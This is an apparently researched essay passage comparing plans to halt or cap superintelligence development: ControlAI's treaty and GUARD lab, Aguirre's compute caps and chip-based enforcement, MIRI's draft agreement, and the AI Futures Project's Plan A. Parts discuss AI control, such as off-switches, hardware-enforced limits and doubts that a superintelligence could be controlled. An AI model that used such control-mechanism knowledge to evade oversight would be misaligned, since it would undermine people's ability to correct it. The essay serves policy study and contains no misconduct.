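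Inspections and sanctions discourage members from cheating but give other countries little reason to join. Docker asked what ControlAI could offer Nigeria, which might expect its economy to grow faster outside the treaty. Miotti's answer was GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, an international laboratory in the spirit of CERN, the European physics centre. Its researchers would work under security as tight as a national defence project's, and could do more advanced work than private companies would be allowed to. Once they had proved a result safe, they would share the benefits with the countries that had signed. A country that wanted better AI could help build it at GUARD, so it would have less reason to start its own programme, which might produce superintelligence by accident or on purpose.

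Docker doubted that Nigeria would see much of this, since almost any important advance in AI can also do harm. Miotti largely accepted the point. He expects controllable AI to resemble AlphaFold in many ways, perhaps as a more powerful version covering most of chemistry and biology. Such a system could help someone design a pathogen that kills millions, even though it would not turn on its users. GUARD might therefore release some results only to member governments. Nigeria would give up a programme of its own now in return for whatever GUARD's officials later judged safe to share. That is a fairly weak offer unless the treaty guarantees some minimum.

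GUARD would also put the world's most advanced AI research in one institution. Miotti recognises that this technology concentrates power by default, and he presents GUARD as the safeguard because a joint project can credibly commit to sharing. Whether that commitment is credible depends on who appoints GUARD's directors and who can overrule them, which he did not go into in the interview.

A commenter suggested that GUARD raise money by selling stock and subscriptions, as companies do, because the industry might then accept the plan more readily and the dangerous period would be shorter. But shareholders would press GUARD to release its products early, and ControlAI wants to free AI research from that pressure.

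### Would the treaty hold in China?

In June 2025, ControlAI and the research organisation Apart Research ran a "red-teaming" sprint, in which participants looked for ways the plan could fail. One participant's essay, *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, examines the incentives of the Chinese officials and companies who would have to carry out the plan. It argues that four of ControlAI's assumptions are unrealistic: that regulators can be independent, that local officials will enforce national rules, that AI companies will comply, and that a government which has signed the treaty will still want to keep it.

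The author's main example of how regulators behave is the case of Ant Group, the financial company founded by Jack Ma. In 2020 China's securities regulator blocked its stock market listing at the last minute, under pressure from central authorities alarmed by Ma's public criticism of financial regulation. The author also cites a 2025 review, *State of AI Safety in China*, which says existing AI rules are enforced in campaigns and calls the enforcement "selective and uneven".

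The Ant case shows a regulator taking orders, but it also shows that the Chinese state can stop one of its most powerful companies almost overnight, which many independent regulators could not do. ControlAI wants regulators with the power to halt a training run and dissolve a company, and China already has something close to that. However, the treaty would lack any check on China's leadership, so the regulator would not stop leaders who wanted to break the rules.

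The author therefore suggests asking China for competence, transparency and outside oversight, and dropping the demand for independence. The model is civil nuclear power, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies that are part of Party-led ministries. The suggestion is sensible, but the precedent is weaker than it looks because China, as one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, chooses which civil facilities to offer for inspection. An AI treaty would need access to every large data centre, including military ones.

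Local governments are a separate problem, because they would do much of the daily enforcement. China promotes local leaders for growth, investment and prestige, and a successful AI company brings all three. During the national air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, governments in the smoggy provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitoring equipment and delayed enforcement to protect their industries. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. In the paper's hypothetical AI equivalent, a "regional champion" has friends in local government who adjust its safety assessments and delay inspections. Candidates include iFlytek in Anhui and the cloud computing centres of Guizhou.

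*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* offers two remedies. The international body could provide equipment, training and standard procedures to local officials, which would also let it monitor them without confrontation. The treaty could also require central control, perhaps through the Communist Party. The paper cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who linked greater involvement by Party members to more transparent food safety regulation, but it expresses uncertainty about the idea because it would give more power to the institution most able to abandon the treaty. The pollution case supports central control as long as Beijing wants the rules enforced.

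Companies might also evade the rules without help from officials. The author cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited weaknesses in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. Its internal oversight did not prevent this. An AI company could similarly train several pieces of a model on local and grey-market chips, keeping each below the licensing limit, then pass a basic audit and merge them into a far more capable model. Splitting a model does not reduce the total computing power it needs, so this works only if nobody adds up the computing power used for all the pieces. Countermeasures include saving copies of a model at intervals during training and checking the training logs against the computing power the company declared, but Chinese chipmakers, data centre operators and officials would have to apply them. The author suggests that the Party committees inside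 technology companies could help, if they cared about AI safety.

The author expects national governments to pose the greatest difficulty, and uses a qualitative payoff grid to compare two kinds of country. A country that depends on foreign chips has good reason to comply, because if it cheats it could lose access to international markets and damage its reputation. A country that makes its own chips has much less to lose, especially if enforcement is weak or slow. China was moving from the first group towards the second, and the author considered the United States to be in the second already.

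A government will cheat if its expected gain from breaking the treaty, G, is greater than p(S + B), where p is the chance that others catch it in time, S is the cost of sanctions, and B is the value of the membership benefits it would lose. If G is 10, p is 0.6, S is 15 and B is 5, the expected penalty is 12, so the government complies. If it learns to make its own chips and S falls to 5, the penalty falls to 6 and it cheats. To keep it in the treaty at the same rate of detection, the other members would have to raise the benefits from 5 to nearly 12.

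These numbers are invented, and G depends heavily on what a government believes. If it thinks superintelligence would kill its own citizens, it has nothing to gain by building it. But the example shows what each part of Phase 1 has to achieve. Inspections and long breakout times raise p, sanctions raise S, and GUARD raises B. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* recommends more penalties and more rewards, including trade restrictions, senior roles in GUARD, exclusive use of the best safety-tested models, and advanced chips with built-in controls. The chips may be the most useful of these, since a country that can buy good ones has less reason to make its own.

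China did not leave any of the broken treaties that the essay lists. North Korea stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until it could develop a bomb, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence became a higher priority, and Russia withdrew from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The author says that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle than China, and warns that assuming China will cheat could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

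The author's sharpest complaint is that ControlAI does not deal with the danger of a state defecting until Phase 1, once the treaty system is in place, although countries need a reason to sign and keep their promises from the beginning. Gideon Daniel Giftson T, another participant in the sprint, similarly found that states needed more incentives to sign, and a reviewer agreed that Phase 0 lacked them. His entry, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, also proposed supervising chips from the point of manufacture and halting general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up, though he did not think even this would guarantee twenty years without superintelligence.

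The complaint is fair, because under Phase 0 the first country to act would restrain itself with no assurance that others would follow. Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who helped to write the plan, commented on a draft of the China essay, but the essay does not report what they thought of the four criticisms. Miotti's interview is only a partial answer because it came eight months before the sprint. He had already argued for sanctions, shared benefits, and verification rather than trust, but he presented international competition as a problem to deal with after the domestic measures had succeeded. ControlAI's later work in Britain has narrowed the gap, since its 2026 bill pairs the ban with international negotiations.

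### A thermometer for intelligence

Even a treaty that every country kept would only maintain the halt. Phase 2 covers what scientists should learn in the meantime. ControlAI most wants them to develop a science of intelligence, including a way to measure it.

Miotti defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and considers it a physical phenomenon like any other. People can see that a mouse is more intelligent than a flower, and a flower more than a rock, but nobody can place an AI on the same scale. He told the Future of Life Institute that people who wanted to measure temperature began by putting one hand in cold water and the other in hot and noting the difference, then gradually developed reliable instruments.

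With such a measure, developers could set safety limits as bridge engineers do. An engineer who knows the strength of the materials can calculate before construction that a bridge would fail under 400 tonnes, apply a safety factor of four, and post a limit of 100 tonnes. Miotti would like scientists to find the level of intelligence at which an AI could overpower people, apply a safety factor, and stop below the resulting limit. Before training a system, developers would know from its design what it could and could not do and how it might fail.

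The bridge calculation works because load and strength are both measured in tonnes. Intelligence has no unit, so nobody can say what a quarter of a dangerous amount would be. It may not even be a single quantity, since current models are much better at some tasks than others. But bridges can also fail in several ways, such as bending, cracking or shaking apart, and engineers check for each one. A science of intelligence could similarly produce a separate limit for each dangerous ability, which would be less elegant than a single overall measure but probably more useful.

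Docker objected that inventors usually build first and find the theory later, as they did with the steam engine. Miotti agreed that people can build AI this way, because they are doing it now. But he worried that people who build this way learn from failures, and that humanity can survive an exploding factory or a crashed plane but might not survive a failed superintelligence. The designers of the first atomic bomb could at least calculate whether it would set fire to the atmosphere, because they had a theory of nuclear physics.

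Having a theory doesn't remove the danger. Miotti himself mentioned nuclear explosions far larger than their makers expected. In the best-known case, the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to the explosion. An error of that size would use up half the margin on the bridge. A young science of intelligence would presumably make larger errors, so its first safety factors would have to be very large.

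Miotti proposes starting by giving AIs and people the same work and comparing their performance. He complained that most benchmarks only rank AIs against each other, and that developers soon train their models to beat them. Policymakers need to know whether a model can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. When Docker mentioned Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test then in preparation, Miotti was unimpressed by the effort to keep making questions harder for AIs. In early 2025 the best score on the full exam was 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 74.2% for a model with access to tools. This is a large improvement, but a government can't work out from these scores how many salespeople the model could replace, so Miotti seems to have been right about what such tests can measure.

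ControlAI's proposed licensing rules already include one such comparison. If an AI outperformed remote workers at their tasks, regulators would treat it as though it had exceeded the limit on computing power, however little its developer had used. This would catch unexpectedly capable small models. In the interview, Miotti did not specify which workers, which tasks or how wide the margin should be. These details matter a good deal now that AI agents do real research at OpenAI.

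A successful science of intelligence would also create a new danger, because people who understood exactly which features make an AI capable could use that knowledge to build a more capable one, just as nuclear physics is useful to both reactor inspectors and bomb makers. The inspections of Phase 1 would therefore become more important as Phase 2 went on.

### Safe-by-design engineering

To control what an AI does with its abilities, rather than just measure them, ControlAI looks to formal verification, in which a machine checks a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Engineers already do this for some military helicopter and nuclear software, although it is slow and expensive.

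Miotti does not expect developers to prove everything about an AI. They could begin with its core components and base their proofs on stated assumptions. They might show, for example, that a system with a fixed amount of computing power and no internet connection cannot do anything catastrophic, even if it can still do minor damage. Such a proof gives no protection if an assumption stops being true, for instance because somebody later connects the system to the internet.

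He hoped that AI would make proofs easier to produce, and cited AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. Because such a system only proves theorems, people could also make it very powerful without much risk. AI has since become extremely good at proving theorems. Writing the specification is harder. A mathematician can state a theorem exactly, but nobody has an exact statement of "does not harm people" that covers every situation an AI might face. Miotti pointed to a project at ARIA, a British government research agency, in which davidad and Bengio were working on a language for such specifications.

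The end product would be transformative AI (AI that can remake the economy) under human control. Miotti sometimes describes it as being like AlphaFold, powerful in one field and harmless outside it. At other times it can automate anything people want automated, which sounds like a general system or a very large collection of narrow ones. These descriptions don't fit together easily. Safety is much easier to show for something like AlphaFold, and Miotti concedes that developers may never be able to set reliable limits on a full superintelligence.

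### How each phase ends

The summary of *A Narrow Path* gives each phase a goal. The measures of Phase 0 should, with "correct execution", prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. Phase 1 should lead to an international oversight system "that does not collapse over time". Phase 2 starts from a world where rogue superintelligence is impossible and the international system is stable. It should produce the scientific foundations for transformative AI under human control.

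Only the first of these goals contains a number, twenty years, and that time could pass before the science has succeeded. The ban might then need an extension, but the summary does not specify who would decide on one or what test they should apply.

The goal of Phase 1 has no threshold either. Nobody can observe that a system "does not collapse", because one that has lasted ten years may still collapse in the eleventh. ControlAI could have chosen a threshold that people can check, such as the signature of every country able to build a frontier model, or a record of inspectors catching violations in time.

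Phase 2 lists what to build but sets no standard for how good it must be. A workable test would not be hard to write. Developers could publish their predictions of a new model's abilities before training it, and regulators could compare the predictions with the results. If the predictions held for several models in a row, with no dangerous surprises in the year after each release, people would have some reason to trust the science. Without a test like this, governments could declare the science mature out of impatience or keep asking for more out of caution.

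It is also unclear whether the plan ever leads to superintelligence. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the goal of Phase 2 was transformative AI and "not super intelligence". He would use the science of intelligence to find where superintelligence begins and stay below that threshold, which suggests that the ban would be permanent and that better measurement would only let people build closer to the limit. Yet he also said that humanity can't risk superintelligence "until we know how to control it", and the summary refers to preventing "rogue" superintelligence. Both phrases are compatible with building a controlled superintelligence later.

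The first reading fits the interview better. Miotti was sceptical of much that people hope to get from superintelligence, even if it did what its makers intended. He argued that no machine could satisfy everyone, because some people want others to suffer and only one person at a time can be the best at something. People would still have to decide how to share the wealth from automation, whether to spend it on exploring space or on comfort at home, and whether to keep human politicians, which he favours. He expects controlled AI to provide the economic growth and scientific progress that people want, and in that case people would lose little under a permanent ban. One commenter otherwise agreed with the plan's summary but wanted a further phase in which people would make themselves more intelligent.

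## Plans that cap computing power: Keep the Future Human and MIRI's draft agreement

ControlAI's plan would halt superintelligence for a fixed twenty years. Two plans from 2025 would halt it until the problem is solved, however long that takes, mainly through a compute cap. This is a legal limit on the number of computing operations anyone may use to train or run an AI. One plan is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. The other is a draft agreement between states from MIRI, which in 2017 still hoped to end the acute risk period by building a minimal AGI.

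Aguirre and MIRI, like ControlAI, use computing power as a rough stand-in for capability because governments can track chips, whereas anyone can copy software for free and send it across a border. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates about 90% of those chips.

### Aguirre's three properties and two caps

Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, a combination he calls the triple intersection, because it would let a machine replace people instead of helping them. A self-driving car is autonomous but does one job, and AlphaFold is expert but narrow. GPT-4 was general, but by his standards it was neither autonomous nor expert. He wants governments to block systems that have all three properties.

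Autonomy and generality are hard to define in law, so Aguirre sets his firmest limits on computing power. No AI's output could depend on more than 10^27 operations in total, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. He limits speed because people would find it hard to supervise a system that thinks much faster than they do. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 a second.

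Aguirre's limit on total operations counts every computation that could have changed the output, so it is stricter than a limit on the training run alone. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to train a model on text written by another model, which itself took 10^27. The new model's total is 1.1 × 10^27, which exceeds the limit even though the company's own training run was far below it. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so these totals would build up from one generation to the next. An inspector would have to know where all the training text came from, which is much harder than metering a single training run.

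Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could hold a secret key and stop working unless a regulator kept sending it signed permission for a set number of further operations. A monitoring station could also check roughly where the chip is by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the station, because no signal travels faster than light. Many phones already have comparable security hardware.

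Aguirre would start in the United States, where the government would ask companies to stop any training run above the cap and would give chipmakers about a year to begin adding the controls. It would then negotiate with China and the other countries that make advanced chips, and together they would set up an agency modelled on the IAEA. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

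### Liability now, licences later

The European Union took about three and a half years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force, and Aguirre doubts that governments have that long. He would begin with liability, which legislators can change faster. Anyone who built or ran an AI in the triple intersection would be liable for the harm it caused, even if they had not been careless. Every company involved would share the liability, and executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer would be exempt if it showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive, provably controllable, or at a tenth of the compute caps or less. Aguirre also wants judges to be able to halt dangerous work before it does harm.

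Liability deters only people who expect to be around to pay, and Aguirre agrees that it is the wrong tool for preventing a catastrophe. He would replace it over time with five tiers of regulation:

- A system that is strong in none of the three properties needs no approval.
- A system that is strong in one may need a safety case before release, depending on how people will use it.
- A system that is strong in two needs registration before training, and a safety case and independent audits before release.
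- A system that is strong in all three needs an approved safety plan before training. Before release, its developer must guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and show that the system has an off-switch nobody can remove.
- Any system above either compute cap is illegal until an international agreement raises the cap.

AGI is therefore legal under this plan if its developer can give the guarantee. Aguirre hopes companies that can't give it will choose not to build AGI. The best AI agents of late 2026 arguably belong in the fourth tier already, since they are general, carry out long tasks unaided and match experts at many of them. A government that adopted the tiers today would probably have to take some existing products off the market.

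### Tool AI

Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for the controllable systems he wants people to build instead. They can still be very powerful. One might be superhuman in a single field, and another might cover every field but only answer questions. Developers could also combine several limited systems that exchange results in a form people can read. Together, these systems could do general work even though none of them came close to being an AGI.

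In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build, Aguirre asks developers to guarantee human control. He defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure, with a reason to believe that figure. Like Miotti, he hopes AI can help with formal verification. He also proposes an American "Apollo project" to develop secure chips, prove that off-switches work, use AI to rewrite existing software to be verifiably secure, and fund science done with AI tools.

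Aguirre expects people to lose "surprisingly little" by stopping at Tool AI. Medicine already has researchers, so he would give them better tools instead of replacing them with "a million digital geniuses". He acknowledges that cures would come later and that this would be a real loss. He answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether society could manage powerful tools, which could be used to design weapons, enable mass persuasion and eliminate jobs.

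The boundary may also be hard to maintain. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. Developers have already turned models that answer questions into agents by connecting them to software tools and running them in a loop.

Under Aguirre's plan, the international agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms. The plan has no end date, but the agency could also raise the cap if that was safe "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". That condition would be extremely hard for a superintelligence to meet, because Aguirre thinks controlling one is close to mathematically impossible. He compares it to a fern trying to control General Motors. In a footnote, he holds out some hope that a general intelligence built by entirely different methods might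 have provable safety properties. He also wants a worldwide discussion before anyone goes further, but he does not say how anyone would know that it had reached a conclusion.

### MIRI's thresholds

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set a cap a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. It is also a tenth of the level at which ControlAI would start to require a licence. A coalition led by the United States and China would apply these rules:

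- Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations is illegal.
- Training one with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Training below 10^22 operations is unrestricted.
- Further training of a model that already exists may use at most 10^23 operations.
- Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a registered and monitored facility within 120 days.

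Aguirre's cap was higher than the training compute of every model that existed when he proposed it. Frontier training runs grow about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so such a cap would soon start to block new ones. MIRI's cap would block them immediately. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, used about three times the compute that MIRI's cap permits. MIRI's draft separately limits further training because between 50 and 100 models were already above the cap in mid-2025, and many had public weights that no treaty could recall.

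The limits on chips make the limits on training harder to evade. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore train small models easily, but training a forbidden one would take far longer.

Finding the clusters is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Below that level, the coalition would depend on sales records, police work and whistleblowers. Member states would offer the whistleblowers asylum.

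If a country broke the rules, whether or not it had signed the agreement, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its project or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member could leave after a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

### Who would govern the halt, and what would stay legal

MIRI's leaders published an earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two versions set nearly the same limits on training and chips and differ mainly in who makes the decisions. A note describes the 16-chip limit as twice what the book calls clearly safe.

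The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide most matters by majority vote. In the later agreement, the council would at first consist only of the United States and China, which would have to agree on everything. A technical body under them would handle the system's daily operation.

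The two-country council reflects the balance of power more realistically, but the United States and China could each block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on their own territory, because such inspections need the council's consent. They would have to rely on their own intelligence services to watch each other, which the agreement encourages. Under the treaty, a majority could order the inspection.

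Most present uses of AI would remain legal in both versions. People could keep running existing models, and companies could keep making chips and selling them to other members as long as inspectors tracked the chips. The governing body could also allow exceptions above the cap for things like self-driving cars and medical technology. Scher and colleagues regard this as a compromise, because a country that cheated could move quickly with the chips still in place. If countries destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, a cheating country might need a decade to rebuild them.

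### How MIRI's halt would end

Both versions have unlimited duration, and neither contains an exit condition in its articles, but Scher and colleagues suggest some in their explanation of the agreement. Alignment researchers should have a record, over years, of solving the problems they set themselves, and experts should agree that methods for aligning a superintelligence work. There should also be strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a single, globally monitored project to carry on development. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. Scher and colleagues expect that meeting these conditions could take decades, and think five years might reduce the risk a good deal but not be enough.

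These conditions are better than a date because outsiders could check at least some of them, such as a track record. But alignment researchers would have to build that record on models below the cap, and MIRI expects the hardest problems to appear only in much more capable systems. Experts might reasonably disagree for a long time about whether success on the small models was evidence about the large ones.

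Under the agreement, the United States and China could end the halt, but only if both agreed. Under the treaty, any country could block an amendment to the ban. But a majority of the council, eight governments, could raise the training limit, which would remove most of the ban's force.

### How much work each plan gives to bounded AI

Aguirre expects bounded AI to find the proofs, secure the world's software, speed up science and perhaps help people negotiate. His exit condition partly depends on such AI, since people are unlikely to verify anything as complicated as an AI without a machine's help.

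MIRI's agreement preserves bounded AI mainly for its ordinary benefits. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can do the alignment research. An early AGI may not be clever enough to solve the problem quickly, and a cleverer one is more dangerous to build. The research would also require an AGI that was already aligned, or a way to get useful work out of one that wasn't, and they think both are unlikely. In their plan, people do most of the thinking, and one proposed use of the delay is to enhance human intelligence.

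MIRI is probably right that nobody should rely entirely on automated alignment research. But its draft agreement also assumes that the AI systems people keep using cannot do much AI research. In August 2025 the authors judged that existing models were not capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through use alone. They warned that once a model could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Since OpenAI's agents already do real research, an agreement signed today would probably need to restrict the use of the newest models, and the authors expect that to require much more intrusive inspections.

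### What a fixed cap buys after ten years

The main technical objection to both plans, which also applies to ControlAI's limits, is that algorithms keep improving. Researchers describe this effect using effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a fixed cap *C* allows *C* × *g*^*t* of effective compute after *t* years.

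The value of *g* is uncertain. MIRI's agreement uses 3, from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. In February 2026, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and his best guess was 10, with an 80% chance that it was between 2 and 50. These rates give the following results for MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after five years | Effective compute after ten years |
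|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 3× (MIRI's figure) | 2.4 × 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^28 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 1.0 × 10^29 | 1.0 × 10^34 |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 3.1 × 10^32 | 9.8 × 10^40 |

The figures for Aguirre's cap are a thousand times higher. At Ho's best guess, developers under MIRI's cap would need only three years to match what Aguirre's cap allows today.

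Some estimates are higher still. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the agreement's lead author, compared models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how fast the computing needed to match an existing level of performance had fallen. He got 16× or 60× a year, depending on how he averaged the results, and overall expected about 20× for the following year. In the comments on the LessWrong version, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the method was unreliable, because its estimates for different performance levels ran from about 2× to nearly 30,000×. He also suspected that two inefficient models had caused the high result, but withdrew that criticism after Scher removed them and still got 16× or 44×. Shah's own forecast for one performance level implied a fall of about 13× in a year, so by the end they did not disagree much.

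Scher measured how fast developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because followers know it can be done and can train on the leader's output. Under a global cap, developers would have no leader to follow beyond the models that already exist, so his figures are a better guide to how soon small developers could reproduce today's best models than to how soon anyone could surpass them.

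The ten-year column is hard to believe at the higher rates. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency, yet their algorithms are not very different. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, some of it written by other AIs. Training a small model to imitate a larger one can also greatly reduce the computing needed. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the computing. Aguirre's way of counting would cancel that reduction because it includes the computing used to train the larger model, whereas MIRI's threshold applies to each training run separately.

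A second explanation is more encouraging for anyone who wants a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that most of the measured progress came from a few inventions that help more when developers use more computing. The largest was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress therefore came from using the transformer with more computing as data centres grew, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas.

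Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this to MIRI's agreement. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold while training runs were growing. If developers had been stuck at 10^18 operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. At the slower rate, a training run at MIRI's cap would achieve as much after five years as about 2.5 × 10^25 operations do today, and after ten years as much as 6 × 10^26, which is still less than Aguirre's cap allows today.

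That may be too optimistic. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real models. The cap is also a million times higher than the 10^18 in Forethought's calculation, so an invention that works better at large scale could already be effective under it. But the transformer also accounts for nearly all of the slower growth, and that gain can't be repeated. How long a fixed cap lasts depends largely on whether anyone finds a comparable invention.

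### Lowering the cap

Both plans allow the cap to fall as algorithms improve. In MIRI's version, the technical body would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to see what that much computing could now achieve, and adjust the limits. Its director could lower them at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Each reduction would therefore have to be negotiated separately, and either country could protect its own industry by not approving it.

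Lower limits also subject more people to monitoring. At MIRI's rate of 3× a year, keeping the same degree of control would mean shrinking the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. At 10× a year, the limit would have to fall that far in little more than a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the eventual result, when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and controls on computing no longer work. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if they could.

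Aguirre largely accepts that a cap will become less effective over time. He cites a finding that the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and concedes that at such a rate a limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Governments would then have to regulate by risk and capability. He thinks the cap is still worth having because it would give them time to learn how. This defence is sensible, but it makes his plan less open-ended than it first appears.

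### Restricting research

MIRI also wants to slow progress in algorithms, so its agreement would restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal unless it made AI more capable in general. The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty goes further, covering all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning and any improvement in the efficiency of using frontier methods, which could include making a chatbot cheaper to run.

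Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for doing it here. Steady research progress would gradually weaken the cap. A sudden advance could do the same without warning. The transformer was one such advance, and on one estimate it brought a 7.2-fold efficiency gain, or about two years of normal progress. Somebody might also find a different approach to AI that needs very little computing power.

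Forethought thinks the case for a research ban is weaker if most algorithmic gains depend on growing computing power, since a hard cap would then slow those gains too. The best evidence against such a dependence comes from Barnett, who co-wrote MIRI's agreement. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models and estimated how much computing each had taken to develop. Half of them would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, and MIRI's agreement lets anyone have 16 without supervision.

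These findings are compatible because Barnett counted innovations without weighing how much each one mattered, and most of the gain came from very few. Researchers could also use a small machine to discover an innovation that helps only on a large one. A cap would probably slow progress considerably but leave some chance of another large advance. The benefit of adding a research ban depends on how likely that advance is, which neither study can establish.

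*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that governments rarely monitor algorithmic research because of the political and practical obstacles. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach without anyone noticing.

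A ban could also prohibit research that the halt is meant to allow time for. Training models on human feedback, for example, came largely out of alignment research, but it also turned language models into useful products. An official deciding whether to permit such work would have to predict which of its effects would matter more.

American courts might also object. MIRI cites as precedent a US law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law is constitutional.

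## Plan A: a year-by-year scenario for a United States–China agreement

Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo set out Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released on 9 July 2026. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Unlike MIRI's agreement, Plan A would let frontier training continue under a ceiling that rises in steps, and would open almost all AI research to the public.

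The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of a race to superintelligence that ends in either extinction or permanent rule by a few people. Vice President JD Vance read that forecast, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### A recommendation written as a story

Kokotajlo's team thinks most AI policies look better in the abstract than they would in practice. Its test, "scenario scrutiny", is to try to write a detailed, believable account of a policy succeeding and see where that fails. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of Plan A's text, explained the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the American government makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart the United States whenever they have a reason to. The team is therefore recommending Plan A's adoption and predicting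 only what would follow.

Readers can't always tell which parts are forecasts and which are hopes. In the scenario, a group of governments called the Consortium makes wise decisions about what AI research to allow. A critic asked in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* whether the team was forecasting this or hoping for it. Alexander himself calls the middle of the story, in which trustworthy AI advisers give voters and politicians the will to adopt good policies, a "pleasant fantasy".

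Of Kokotajlo's justifications for Plan A, the one Alexander remembers best is that it sets a minimum standard for other policies. Anyone who proposes a ban on data centres, or weaker safety rules to keep up with China, should be able to describe where their policy leads, and voters should ask whether the result is at least as good as Plan A. The plan can serve this purpose even if no government is likely to adopt it. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because a real policy has to survive bad American decisions and Plan A assumes there are none. Comparing scenarios written under the same rules would be fairer, and Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, asked for more of them. The team sketches four alternatives, including Plan D, in which the race continues, and Plan S, which shuts down large-scale AI research.

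### How the agreement comes about

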